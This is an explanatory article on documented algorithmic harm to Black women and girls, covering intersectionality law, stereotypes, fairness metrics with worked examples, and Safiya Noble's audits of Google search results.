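# Algorithmic harm to Black women and girls: documented cases of stereotyping, erasure and exclusion by AI systems

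## What counts as algorithmic harm, and why Black women and girls are studied as a group

Algorithmic harm is harm to people caused by an automated system's output or decision, whether or not anyone intended it. A system can cause it by rejecting a loan application, failing to recognise a face, or filling a page of search results with insults. Research on how this harm affects Black women and girls has grown since the early 2010s, when the information scholar Safiya Noble searched Google for "Black girls" and found pornography near the top of the results. It now covers search engines, face recognition, language models (systems trained on text to produce or score text) and image generators (models that make pictures from written descriptions). Much of the field's vocabulary comes from law and Black feminist thought, and predates these systems.

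### The kinds of harm

Most researchers still start from the distinction between allocative and representational harm, which Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach introduced to machine learning and Crawford made widely known in a 2017 conference talk. Gizmodo (2017) quoted Crawford as saying that an allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Imposing a burden, such as an arrest, also counts. A bank's software would cause allocative harm if it rejected Black women whose incomes and debts matched those of white women it accepted. Representational harm lies in how a system depicts a group, for example by demeaning it or leaving it out. A photo app that filed a Black woman's graduation portraits under "housekeeping" would cause representational harm, even though she would lose no money or job.

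Representational and allocative harm often occur together, since a recruiter who has seen enough such labels may read an application differently. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on testing language models, argues that representational harm contributes to allocative harm in many cases. It adds that researchers rarely benchmark the real-world disparities that follow from generated text, because tests of the text itself are much easier to build. As a result, there is far more research on what systems produce than on how it affects people.

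Stereotyping is a form of representational harm in which a system's output ties a group to a fixed set of traits or roles. A story-writing program that gives every Black woman a sharp tongue and a job as a cleaner is stereotyping, even if each story is harmless by itself. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more strictly. Under its definition, a stereotyping statement treats members of a group as alike and as different from other people, and treats the trait as a mark of really belonging to the group. The definition includes flattering and neutral stereotypes, which matters for Black women because one of the most common stereotypes about them is flattering.

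Erasure is the absence or near absence of a group from output in which it could be expected to appear. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text), Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can establish an erasure without naming a better alternative to compare with. Suppose an image generator draws a hundred nurses for a city where 30% of nurses are Black women, and only one of the nurses it draws is a Black woman. Under their definition, a researcher has to state who is missing (Black women who nurse), where (the pictures), what knowledge the pictures should reflect (who works as a nurse in that city), which historical pattern the output repeats (leaving Black women out of pictures of professionals), and what a better set would look like (about thirty Black women). The erasure is the gap between one and thirty.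 The gap would be a different size if it were measured against the national workforce, so any figure for erasure depends on the choice of baseline.

*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) uses "erasure" more narrowly. It classes a group's absence as one form of "omission" and defines erasure as showing a group with the attributes of another, usually dominant, group. Under this definition, an image generator that produces many pictures of Black women but gives them all long straight hair would still be committing erasure.

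Exclusion occurs when a system fails to work for a person or denies them access or opportunity. For example, an office door with a face scanner might open for everyone on the team except the one Black woman. Exclusion does not fit neatly into the older division between representational and allocative harms. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and put poor performance for particular groups in a separate category, "quality-of-service harm". The door's failure belongs in that category, but if the woman loses pay for arriving late, it is an allocative harm as well. Shelby and colleagues accept such overlaps and warn against treating their categories as strictly separate.

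Researchers also differ over when a representational harm takes place. Corvi and colleagues hold that it can occur as soon as a system produces an output, because depicting one group as ranking below another helps to entrench that ranking. Changes in what readers believe or feel may come then or later. A sceptic could reply that an output nobody reads entrenches nothing. The dispute matters in practice because a study that collects outputs measures how a system behaves, while finding out how those outputs affect people requires studying people.

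### A car plant in St. Louis

The case for treating Black women as a separate group comes from employment law. In January 1974 the General Motors assembly plant in St. Louis cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378. The union contract required the plant to lay off the most recently hired workers first, and the cut reached back to people hired after May 1968. Before 1970 the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 Black women for hourly production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Every Black woman in production lost her job in the layoffs, though the janitor kept hers.

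Five of the women, including Emma DeGraffenreid, sued. They argued that the seniority rule looked neutral but continued the effects of the firm's earlier refusal to hire Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against them. The judge held that they could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both". The sex claim failed partly because General Motors had hired women, all of them white, before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect. The judge thought the race claim viable but wanted it merged with another suit alleging race discrimination at the plant in general, where a firm could defend itself by pointing to the Black men it employed. The plaintiffs objected that a merger would defeat the purpose of suing as Black women.

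In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used this case as the central example in an argument about how courts, feminists and civil rights campaigners reason. Under discrimination law, as Crenshaw describes it, the question is whether a person would have fared better "but for" her sex or "but for" her race. This is easiest to answer for someone with a single disadvantage, so white women become the standard case of sex discrimination and Black men the standard case of race discrimination. The law then protects a Black woman only as far as her experience resembles that of one group or the other. Crenshaw called this way of thinking a "single-axis framework". The alternative, intersectionality, is the view that people who belong to several groups at once can be treated in ways that no single membership explains.

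The term "intersectionality" comes from an analogy with traffic. A person standing at an intersection can be hit by a car from either road, or by cars from both at once, and the skid marks may not show which driver caused the injury. Crenshaw's claim covers more than harms unique to Black women. They sometimes face the discrimination that white women face, Crenshaw writes, sometimes the kind that Black men face, often the two combined, and sometimes a kind aimed at Black women as such.

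In a second case in the article, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the court made the opposite mistake. The plaintiff had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, and the court doubted that she could represent white women, so she could not use the firm's figures for women as a whole. Over the period in dispute, white men held between 70 and 77 per cent of first-level supervisory posts and Black women between 0 and 2.2 per cent. But the firm employed so few Black women that promoting two of them would have produced the number expected by chance, and the court found that the firm had no case to answer. It is harder to prove anything statistically about a smaller group, and studies of software have the same problem.

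The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit declined to endorse all of the trial judge's reasoning in *DeGraffenreid*, upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent part of the case back. In 1980 another appeals court held that the Civil Rights Act does protect Black women as a distinct group. Crenshaw acknowledges that ruling but argues that even the more sympathetic courts treated Black women's claims as departures from the norm.

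The same mistake occurs outside the courts, in software testing. A face recognition test might include 100 women, 10 of them Black, and 100 Black people, 10 of them women, with the same ten Black women in both groups. If the software fails on five of those ten and on nobody else, its error rate is 5 per cent for women and 5 per cent for Black people, which might pass inspection. The error rate for Black women is 50 per cent, but testers who check only sex and race separately would not calculate it.

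Computing researchers have often not studied Black women and girls as a group. *The Intersectional Divide* (Slater-Taylor, 2024) reviewed 157 works on race, gender and AI from the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery. Of these, 39 focused on Black women or girls, and the other 118 either did not mention them or used them as data points in a larger study. The ratio is at best a rough measure of neglect, because the search terms included general words such as "diversity", which returned work that was never intended to study Black women.

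There is a case against studying Black women as a group, or at least for doing so carefully. Schelenz (2025), in *Black feminism and Artificial Intelligence*, defends the approach because it shows how institutions sort people, a pattern that studies of individuals would miss. But Schelenz also warns that writing about "Black women's experience" can make it sound like one fixed thing, much as a stereotype does. Schelenz adds that Black feminist work has focused mostly on race, gender and class, and less on religion. The category "Black women" may therefore be too broad to describe the experience of a Black Muslim woman.

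### Misogynoir and the older images

Moya Bailey, a scholar of Black and women's studies, coined "misogynoir" for the hostility that Black women in particular face. The word joins "misogyny" to *noir*, French for black. Bailey told The Allusionist, a podcast about language, that it came out of about a week of trying alternatives in 2008, during work on a dissertation. In *On Misogynoir*, Bailey and Trudy describe it as the anti-Black racist misogyny that Black women experience, and complain that writers who took up the word often failed to credit the two Black women who had spread it. Bailey has also objected to stretching it to cover all women of colour. The word needs some care when applied to software, since a program has no hostility of its own. It fits the people who wrote the insults that a program repeats, and the content of the output.

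That content tends to follow a few old stereotypes. The "Sapphire", named after a character in the radio comedy *Amos 'n' Andy*, is loud and angry. The "Jezebel" is hypersexual, an image that slaveholders used to excuse rape. The "Mammy" is a devoted servant who never tires. A related but more recent stereotype, the "strong Black woman", carries every burden and needs no help. Schelenz reports that search engines and chatbots now spread the first three at scale.

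The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins called such figures "controlling images" in *Black Feminist Thought* (1990). She argued that they make inequality look natural and shift the blame for it onto the women at the bottom. If people believe that Black women are domineering by nature, they can blame a family's poverty on the mother and see no need to change wages or housing. The image of the strong Black woman has a similar effect, though it sounds like praise. For example, a chatbot might praise a Black woman's resilience when it would offer a white woman practical help.

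These images also explain why a test for ordinary sexism can miss bias against Black women. Crenshaw disputed the claim, common in feminist writing of the 1980s, that society teaches everyone to see women as dependent and passive, objecting that nobody sees Black women as passive. A researcher who tests a language model only for stereotypes of women as meek and helpless could find a low score for Black women and wrongly conclude that the model does not stereotype them.

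### Adultification in people

Adultification bias is the tendency to see Black girls as older, more culpable and more sexually mature than white girls of the same age. Psychologists measured a similar bias in people years before anyone asked language models comparable questions, though the best-known early work mostly concerned boys. In *The Essence of Innocence* (2014), Phillip Atiba Goff and colleagues asked American college students, most of them white, how innocent children of different ages are. Race made little difference for children under ten, but from age ten upwards the students rated Black children as less innocent than white children. In another experiment, students overestimated the age of Black boys suspected of a felony by about four and a half years and held them more culpable than white boys.

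*Girlhood Interrupted* (2017), a Georgetown Law report by Rebecca Epstein, Jamilia Blake and Thalia González, surveyed 325 adults across the United States. Each respondent answered questions about either Black girls or white girls, so nobody was asked to compare the two. Compared with respondents asked about white girls, those asked about Black girls thought the girls needed less nurturing, protection and comfort, and knew more about sex and other adult topics. The gap appeared from the age of five and was widest between five and fourteen. The survey measured opinions about girls in general and did not observe how teachers or police officers treated them. The report's link between these opinions and harsher school discipline is a plausible inference from separate records.

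### How the systems produce output

For each query, a search engine ranks the web pages in its index by a score that combines how well their words match the query with signals such as links and earlier clicks. The order therefore depends on what people have published and clicked on, and on how the company weighs the signals.

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from other pictures. It reports a possible match when the similarity score passes the face-match threshold, which the operator can often set.

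A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then apply post-training to shape its behavior, which can include attempts to reduce bias. The model writes by predicting repeatedly, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

Image generators learn from captioned pictures. Many start with random noise and refine it in steps until it fits the user's description. If the description omits a detail, such as the race of "a doctor", the model fills it in from patterns in its training data.

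### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study these systems in several ways, each suited to a different question.

- Outside audits of working products: what did an ordinary user get at the time of the test?
- Benchmark tests on a labelled set of cases: how often does a system err for each subgroup, meaning people defined by two or more attributes together?
- Outcome records: who was in fact ranked lower, flagged or misdiagnosed?
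- Correspondence experiments, in which otherwise identical cases differ only in a signal of identity such as a name: does that signal change the result?
- Content analyses of generated stories and pictures: which traits and roles recur, and who is missing?
- Surveys and interviews: what have Black women and girls noticed, and what did it do to them?
- Case reports: how did a failure unfold in one person's life?

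## Theory: how race, gender and religion can combine, and how to measure it

Psychologists disagree about what happens to people who face both racism and sexism. Different theories predict that Black women will fare worst of all, go unnoticed, or escape some of the harm that falls on Black men. These theories describe how people treat one another, but software learns from what people have written, photographed and decided, so any of these patterns could reappear in its output.

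### Rival predictions

According to the theory of double jeopardy, someone in two disadvantaged groups suffers more discrimination than someone in only one. In the simplest version, the disadvantages add up, so a Black woman bears the penalty Black men bear plus the penalty white women bear. Berdahl and Moore found this pattern in a 2006 study of workplace harassment, where Black women reported the most racial and sexual harassment combined and white men reported the least.

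The disadvantages may also interact, so their combined effect differs from their sum. General Motors' hiring in St. Louis before 1970, for example, is hard to explain as a penalty for race plus a penalty for sex. In *Stereotyping, prejudice, and discrimination at the intersection of race and gender*, Hudson, Myer and Berney (2024) reviewed the main theories and found very few experiments on double jeopardy in either form, though studies of health and disability support it.

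The psychologists Valerie Purdie-Vaughns and Richard Eibach proposed in 2008 that people often overlook Black women because they seem typical of neither Black people nor women. People tend to picture a man when they think of a Black person, and a white woman when they think of a woman. Purdie-Vaughns and Eibach called this intersectional invisibility. In an experiment by Sesko and Biernat, participants asked to recall who had said what remembered Black women less often and less accurately than other speakers. Invisibility can also protect Black women. Hudson and colleagues cite evidence that observers penalise them less than Black men or white women for aggressive leadership, but another experiment found that people judged Black women the least effective leaders when an organisation failed.

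The subordinate male target hypothesis of Jim Sidanius and Felicia Pratto holds instead that racial discrimination falls mainly on the men of lower-ranking groups, because men in the dominant group treat them as rivals for status and resources. Women in those groups suffer discrimination mainly as women. In a simulation by Plant and colleagues, white participants were biased towards shooting Black men but not Black women. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) found that résumés with Black men's names did worst when language models ranked them. Hudson and colleagues caution that researchers have mostly tested the hypothesis in settings where people picture men by default, which makes a larger racial gap among men more likely.

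To tell these theories apart, a study needs to measure the same outcome for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Comparing only Black women with white men is little help, because several of the theories predict a gap between them. If the disadvantages add up, the gap between Black and white women should equal the gap between Black and white men. If Black men are the main target, the gap should be larger among men. *Damned if she does* (Buhl, Asbrock and colleagues, 2024) states the hypothesis this way.

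Testing for invisibility requires at least two outcomes, one where attention helps and one where it hurts. Invisibility predicts, for instance, that Black women will be missing from pictures of engineers but will draw fewer fraud alerts. The male target hypothesis also predicts fewer fraud alerts for Black women than for Black men, but it gives no reason to expect Black women to be missing from the pictures. Hudson and colleagues think each theory has some support and that the useful question is where each one holds.

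### The interaction effect

The interaction effect is the part of a subgroup's outcome left over after adding up the separate effects of race and gender. For Black women the formula is:

**(Black women − white women) − (Black men − white men)**

Each term is the rate at which something happens to that group. Suppose a hiring tool draws up a shortlist from 1,250 applicants, with these invented results:

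| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 500 | 240 | 48% |
| White women | 500 | 260 | 52% |
| Black men | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| Black women | 50 | 15 | 30% |

The interaction effect is (30 − 52) − (55 − 48), or −29 percentage points. Compared with white men, white women do 4 points better in this example and Black men do 7 points better. If those advantages added up, 59% of Black women would make the shortlist, but only 30% do.

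An auditor who checked race and gender separately would find nothing wrong. The tool shortlists 275 of 550 women and 350 of 700 men, 50% in each case. It also shortlists 125 of 250 Black applicants and 500 of 1,000 white applicants, again 50%. There are so few Black women that slightly higher rates for white women and Black men hide Black women's lower rate.

A negative interaction is bad for Black women when the outcome is desirable, such as a job, but a positive one is bad when the outcome is an error or an arrest. An interaction of zero does not show that a system is fair. If hiring rates were 60% for white men, 50% for white women, 45% for Black men and 35% for Black women, the interaction would be zero and Black women would still do worst. With rates of 60%, 55%, 35% and 50% in the same order, the interaction would be +20 points, the pattern that the male target hypothesis predicts.

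Whether race and gender appear to interact also depends on the scale. Suppose software has error rates of 1% for white men, 2% for white women, 5% for Black men and 10% for Black women. Women's error rate is double men's in both races, so an analyst who compares ratios would report no interaction. The gap between women and men is 1 percentage point among white people and 5 among Black people, so an analyst who compares differences would report an interaction of 4 points. Both would be right, so a claim that race and gender "interact" means little unless the researcher names the scale.

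### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named the problem of results that look fair for each broad group but unfair for a subgroup. The term comes from drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In the paper's example, a population has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and a program accepts all the Black men and white women but nobody else. It therefore accepts half of each race and half of each gender. The interaction effect is −200 points, the most extreme value possible, yet white men do as badly as Black women. A study should therefore publish all four acceptance rates along with the interaction.

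This can happen without anyone rigging the program. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later work in which common methods for removing bias equalised results for single groups but left substantial gaps between subgroups.

Kearns and colleagues proposed a stricter standard called subgroup fairness. For each subgroup, an auditor multiplies the gap between its rate and the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the population, then checks that the result is below a set limit. In the hiring example, the overall rate is 50%. Black women's rate is 20 points lower and they make up 4% of applicants, which gives 0.8 points. White women's rate is 2 points higher and they make up 40% of applicants, which also gives 0.8 points. The measure therefore treats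 the 20-point shortfall and the 2-point advantage as equally large.

Kearns and colleagues used the weighting because nobody can reliably estimate a tiny group's rate. They also point out that some limit on subgroups is necessary, because any imperfect program is "unfair" to the set of people it gets wrong. Even with a limit, there can be many subgroups to search. They proved that finding the worst-treated one can be too hard for any efficient method, but ordinary learning methods can often do it in practice. Their training procedure is a game between two programs. A "Learner" proposes a way of classifying people, an "Auditor" looks for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap, and the Learner adjusts.

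Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, objected that the weighting gives least protection to small minorities, who often suffer most from discrimination. Their alternative, differential fairness, compares every pair of subgroups by ratio:

**e^(−ε) ≤ (rate for one subgroup ÷ rate for another) ≤ e^ε**

The condition must hold for every outcome, including rejection. The system's score is the smallest ε (epsilon) that satisfies the condition, and zero means perfect equality. In the hiring example, the most unequal pair is Black men and Black women, with a ratio of 55 to 30, or 1.83, so ε is about 0.61. The idea extends a guideline in US employment regulations, under which a selection rate below 80% of the advantaged group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. That threshold corresponds to an ε of about 0.22.

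Group size does not affect ε. If only 10 Black women had applied and 3 had made the shortlist, ε would stay at 0.61, while their subgroup fairness score would fall from 0.8 points to about 0.2. Foulds and colleagues also proved that a system that meets the standard for the finest subgroups also meets it for women as a whole and for Black people as a whole. However, ε is unstable because it depends on the most extreme pair of subgroups, and small subgroups are more likely to have extreme rates by chance.

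Neither measure isolates the interaction effect. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, generated five sets of 10,000 imaginary loan applications and built a different pattern of bias into each. The measures they tested, which included versions of both standards, gave higher scores when separate race and gender effects added up than when only the combination mattered. Scores rose with either kind of bias, so a high score could not be used to tell which kind was present. Their test is also flawed, because they define purely intersectional discrimination as leaving the pooled results for race and gender equal, but a bias that affects only Black women also shifts the pooled results for women and for Black people.

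### Adding religion

Two categories each for race and gender make four subgroups. Also dividing people into Muslims and non-Muslims makes eight, and using four religious categories instead makes sixteen. The number of people in the study stays the same, so each subgroup shrinks.

The usual measure of the resulting uncertainty is the standard error, which for a rate *p* among *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 50 Black women in the hiring example, with a rate of 30%, it is 6.5 points. Suppose 10 of them are Muslim and 3 of those 10 make the shortlist. The standard error for this group is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 10), or 14.5 points. A rough 95% interval runs from 2% to 58%, so the true rate could be close to zero or higher than the average applicant's. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 233 Black Muslim women. If there are 10 in every 1,250 applicants, that would require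 a pool of about 29,000.

Under the typical definition of fairness given in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a system's performance for each group must be within a small margin of its performance for everybody. In a subgroup of ten people, chance alone would produce a gap larger than any margin worth setting. Interaction effects are even harder to estimate because the errors in all the rates accumulate. The interaction of −29 points in the hiring example has a standard error of about 8 points, and the 50 Black women contribute two-thirds of the variance (the square of that error). To find out whether the interaction between race and gender differs for Muslims, a researcher has to subtract one interaction from another, a calculation that uses eight uncertain rates.

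Experiments on software partly avoid this problem because researchers can create as many test cases as they like. Wilson and Caliskan computed nearly 40,000 comparisons of résumés and job descriptions for each model. But they used only 20 names for each subgroup, and testing the same name thousands of times reveals little about names outside the list.

### Are equal rates fair?

The philosopher Youjin Kong argues in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022) that equal rates across subgroups do not amount to justice. Kong imagines a philosophy graduate programme that uses an algorithm for admissions. Thirty white men and three Black women apply, and the algorithm admits ten of the men and one of the women. The admission rates are equal, but the programme perpetuates the shortage of Black women in the profession. By a 2016 estimate, only about 40 had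 ever earned an American doctorate in philosophy. Kong attributes the shortage to a lack of mentors and to departments that do not take Black feminist thought seriously. On this view, a fair algorithm might admit two or all three of the Black women.

A defender of parity could reply that the example is about sharing out a scarce good and does not apply to errors. Nobody benefits from a wrongful arrest, so there is no case for wrongly arresting more white men to even things up. But equal error rates can also coexist with injustice. Suppose face recognition produces a false match in one search in a thousand for every subgroup, and police search for Black women three times as often per head as for white women. Black women would then suffer three times as many false matches per head, and a test that found equal error rates would not reveal this.

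This illustrates Kong's broader complaint that computer scientists divide people by attributes such as race and gender but neglect the racism and sexism that make those attributes matter. If face datasets contain few Black women, Kong wants researchers to ask who collected the pictures, under what working conditions, and who was hired to check the results. The criticism is less fair to Foulds and colleagues, who start from oppression. They favour similar outcomes across groups because poverty and racism lower people's measured qualifications, so even an accurate prediction can perpetuate past injustice. People also often learn that there is a disparity to explain by comparing subgroup rates. Kong does not propose giving up attributes altogether, and the two kinds of work are compatible.

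Kong also sees a dilemma in choosing which subgroups to test. Thirty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion combinations, many of them with no members. Testing only the subgroups large enough to measure leaves out people who are scarce in the data because of discrimination, which Kong calls another form of fairness gerrymandering. Researchers could count only the attributes that the law protects, but Kong answers that the law is slow and has only recently protected sexual orientation and gender identity. Kong's objection is a good reason to make researchers defend their choice of subgroups, but it does not show that every choice is arbitrary. A long record of discrimination supports testing for race and gender together, and there may be no such record for, say, race and home town.

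### Deciding who is a Black woman

Every rate for Black women depends on how the researcher identified them, and the methods do not pick out the same people.

Surveys usually rely on self-report, which suits the study of a woman's experience because it records how she sees herself. It is less useful for predicting how a system will treat her, because a face scanner may work for a light-skinned woman who identifies as Black and fail for her darker-skinned sister. Self-reports of harm also miss harm that people don't know about, such as when an algorithm never shows them a job advertisement. Buhl and colleagues relied on such reports when they re-tested the male target hypothesis.

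Tests of face software often sort photographs by skin type, which a researcher can judge from the picture. But skin type is not the same as race. The darker group would include a dark-skinned woman from southern India and might leave out a light-skinned Black woman. The two are easy to confuse. Kong introduces one well-known test as covering "women with darker skin tones" and in the next sentence gives the error rates for "Black women". Sorting by skin type also misses failures that have other causes. Kong notes, for example, that airport scanners tend to flag braids and Afros as signs of risk.

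Hiring experiments usually signal race and gender through an applicant's name. Wilson and Caliskan put 80 first names on otherwise identical résumés and gave every applicant the surname Williams, which Black and white Americans bear in nearly equal numbers. They chose the most distinctive Black men's names in a database and matched the other groups' names to them by how often they appear in a large body of text. To reflect the population, they made the white names about five and a half times as common as the Black ones, so a model's familiarity with a name could account for part of the racial gap. Names also suggest age and class, and the method leaves out Black women whose names are not distinctively Black, such as Emily. Adding religion makes measurement harder, since "Fatima" suggests a Muslim woman but gives little indication of her race.

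Researchers who study chatbots can state the identity in the prompt, so they don't have to guess whether the model has recognised it. But few job applicants or patients announce their race this way, and a model may handle an explicit label more cautiously than a name. Labels can also combine several traits. In *Invisible Influences*, Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues (2026) gave five language models personas to adopt, including a "Black woman with disability in corporate America", and measured how the answers changed. None of the other five personas was a Black man or a white woman with the same disability and workplace, so the results cannot separate the effect of race from that of gender, disability or workplace.

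## Outside audits of search engines and advertising

Anyone can audit a search engine by typing in a phrase, recording the results, and comparing them with those for another phrase. The auditor does not have to decide who is a Black woman, because the phrase names the group. The best-known audits date from 2009 to 2022, and the companies have changed their products since, so the findings below describe earlier versions.

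### Noble's searches

Safiya Noble searched Google for "black girls" in 2009, after her friend André Brock told her to see what happened. She thought the results were an aberration. Later, as a doctoral student, she was looking for something to do with her preteen stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, and ran the search again while they sat a few feet away. Pornography filled the page, although she had expected the Black feminist reading on her laptop to change the results. *A Society, Searching*, a chapter of her book (Noble, 2018), dates this second search to spring 2011, but elsewhere she dates it to autumn 2010.

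The best-documented search is from 18 September 2011, when Noble saved the first page of results for a query that did not include "porn" or "sex". By her count in *Google Search* (2013), five of the first ten results sexualised Black girls, three were blogs about Black women's social or cultural life, and one belonged to a British band of white men called Black Girls. She does not classify the tenth. All the advertisements beside the results were also sexual, and the women in them appeared to be adults.

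Noble analysed the page using critical discourse analysis. She examined the wording of the results, clicked through to see whether the sites matched their descriptions, and compared both with the way American media have portrayed Black women since slavery. She concluded that the page repeated the Jezebel stereotype. This method is suited to interpreting what a page means, but not to estimating how many people saw a similar one. Results varied with location, search history and whether the user had turned on a pornography filter, although Noble argues that most users in 2011 still got much the same page.

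In *What Search Engines Say About Women* (2012), a magazine article, Noble reported that searches for "Latinas" and "Asian women" returned results about pornography, dating and fetishes. "Black women" returned sites about "angry black women" and articles on why Black women were supposedly less attractive. These results fit the Sapphire stereotype of the angry Black woman, whereas the search using "girls" instead of "women" had produced the hypersexual Jezebel stereotype.

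In 2013 Noble looked at results for Asian, Indian, Latina and white girls. In an extract from her book published in Time, she wrote that these results also showed girls as commercialised, sexualised or exotic. The Markup (2020), a news site that investigates technology companies, reported that Noble's students had found milder results for "White girls" than for "Black girls". The saved page from 2011 covers only one phrase, so it cannot show an interaction between race and gender.

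On 25 January 2013, Noble also typed "why are black women so" into Google and saved the suggestions that appeared. The cover of her book shows nine endings: angry, loud, mean, attractive, lazy, annoying, confident, sassy and insecure. The first three fit the Sapphire stereotype, though two of the others are compliments.

Google later changed the results for "black girls", but Noble's accounts differ on when. In a note dated 15 April 2012 in *Missed Connections*, she thanked Google for a change after which pornography was no longer the main source of information about Black girls. The extract in Time dates the change to about five months after her spring 2012 magazine article. According to her 2013 article, by the end of 2012 the top result was a site whose name called Black girls "easy". All three accounts could be true if the results kept changing. The Markup found that by 2020 the search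 led to nonprofit groups such as Black Girls Code.

Noble wrote in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) that Google's results for "black girls" had changed, but the publisher's description of the book said, in the present tense, that the search was likely to bring up sexually explicit terms. In February 2018 the official Twitter account of the IEEE, an association of engineers, attacked the book because a new search did not match that description. The staff member involved had not read the book, and apologised. A saved page is good evidence of what Google showed on a particular day, and repeating the search years later can neither confirm nor refute it.

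### How such a page can arise without intent

Several ordinary processes working together could produce a page like the one Noble saved, even if nobody at Google disliked Black girls.

The first is word matching. Pornographers sort performers by race and call adult women "girls", so their pages repeat the exact phrase "black girls" many times. A page for teenagers about hair or history may never use the phrase.

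Links matter too. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, borrowed an idea from the study of academic citations and treated a link to a page as a vote for it. Votes from highly ranked pages count for more. The original formula, called PageRank, was:

**score = (1 − d) + d × (s₁/n₁ + s₂/n₂ + …)**

Here s₁ is the score of the first page that links to the site, n₁ is the number of links on that page, and so on for the other linking pages. The constant d was usually 0.85. Suppose four school pages, each with a score of 1 and ten links, link to a charity for Black girls. The charity scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.4, or 0.49. Suppose a pornography company also owns forty sites, each with a score of 0.5 and five links, that all link to its main site. The main site scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 4, or 3.55, about seven times as much as the charity.

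The formula ignores why someone made a link, so a link from a page condemning a site helps that site as much as a link from a page recommending it. Google has since added many other signals, and in early 2013 it said it used more than 200 factors.

Clicks can strengthen the effect. Noble quotes a trade writer who explains that clicking on or ignoring a result affects later rankings. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 people who search for "black girls" want pornography, and the other 600 want thirty different things, with twenty people wanting each. Pornographic pages would get far more clicks than any other kind, even though most searchers wanted something else.

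Site owners also try to raise their own rankings, a business known as search engine optimisation. They rewrite pages around a popular phrase, put it in the site's name and arrange for other sites to link to them. Pornography companies had the money and the incentive to do this. The same process can help others if they have enough publicity. Noble found Black Girls Rock!, a nonprofit, high on the first page of results while it was running a national campaign for a television special.

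Advertisements reach the page through a separate system, in which an advertiser chooses phrases, sets a maximum daily budget and pays Google for each click. Google did not block explicit advertisements from this system until 2014, according to the extract in Time, which helps to explain the advertisements Noble saw in 2011.

Noble goes further and says that advertising also influences the unpaid results. Google has long denied that advertisers can buy a higher unpaid ranking, and the question cannot be settled from saved pages. But Noble can point to Google's founders, Brin and Page, who wrote as students that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

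Autocomplete bases its suggestions largely on common past searches that begin with the words a user has typed. If many people have asked why Black women are "so angry", the next person who types the first few words will see that ending and may choose it out of curiosity, which adds another query to the count. The wording of an audit's test phrase also affects the results, since people who start a question with "why are they so" often have a complaint.

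Google's search suggestions also change. In 2013 an advertising agency made posters for the United Nations that placed the suggestions over women's mouths, including one that women "cannot" be trusted. In Sociology Lens' *Autocompletes of Sexism and Inequality*, a sociologist repeated the searches and found that the wording was partly different but the suggestions were much the same in their hostility.

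### Does search only mirror its users?

Noble objected to the United Nations posters because they blamed users and omitted the search engine's role. Google had made a similar defence of its results for the word "Jew", which included Holocaust-denial sites. It said that computers ranked the pages automatically, and encouraged people to search for "Jews" or "Jewish people" instead.

This defence has some merit. Google did not make the pornography or write the insulting questions. A search engine has to predict what people want from two or three words, and if a large share of those who type "black girls" want pornography, showing it to them is a correct prediction. A company that rearranged results by hand whenever they offended someone would also have great power over what the public reads.

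Noble answers that popularity does not excuse the result. Even if every Black girl in the country searched for herself, she argues, people looking for pornography would still outnumber them, so a ranking based on popularity gives a minority no control over what appears under its own name. She adds that those users had not explicitly asked for pornography. This is a strong point because wrongly showing pornography does much more harm than wrongly leaving it out. An adult who wants it can add one word to the query, while a ten-year-old who wants to read about girls like herself will already have seen the pornographic results and has no obvious word to add to avoid them.

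Google's own conduct also weakens the idea that its search results could only reflect what was already on the web. In 2002 researchers at Harvard concluded that the company was filtering neo-Nazi sites out of its results in Germany and France, where the law required it. In June 2016 a Black teenager, Kabir Ali, posted a video showing that an image search for "three black teenagers" returned mug shots, while "three white teenagers" returned wholesome pictures. Google described the results as beyond its control. One of Ali's followers later showed that the results for white teenagers now included a criminal and those for Black teenagers included more wholesome pictures. Noble asked a reporter who was responsible for Google's algorithm if Google was not.

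The evidence supports holding Google responsible for how it weighted the signals and for leaving the results in place after people complained, but it does not support every claim in Noble's book. Her central charge is that Google biases search towards its own profits, and she describes racism and sexism as profitable. But in the 2013 article she writes that she does not look deeply at what Google or its advertisers intend. Links, clicks and neglect could have produced the same page, so to show that profit caused the ranking, a researcher would need internal records or an experiment that changed only the advertising.

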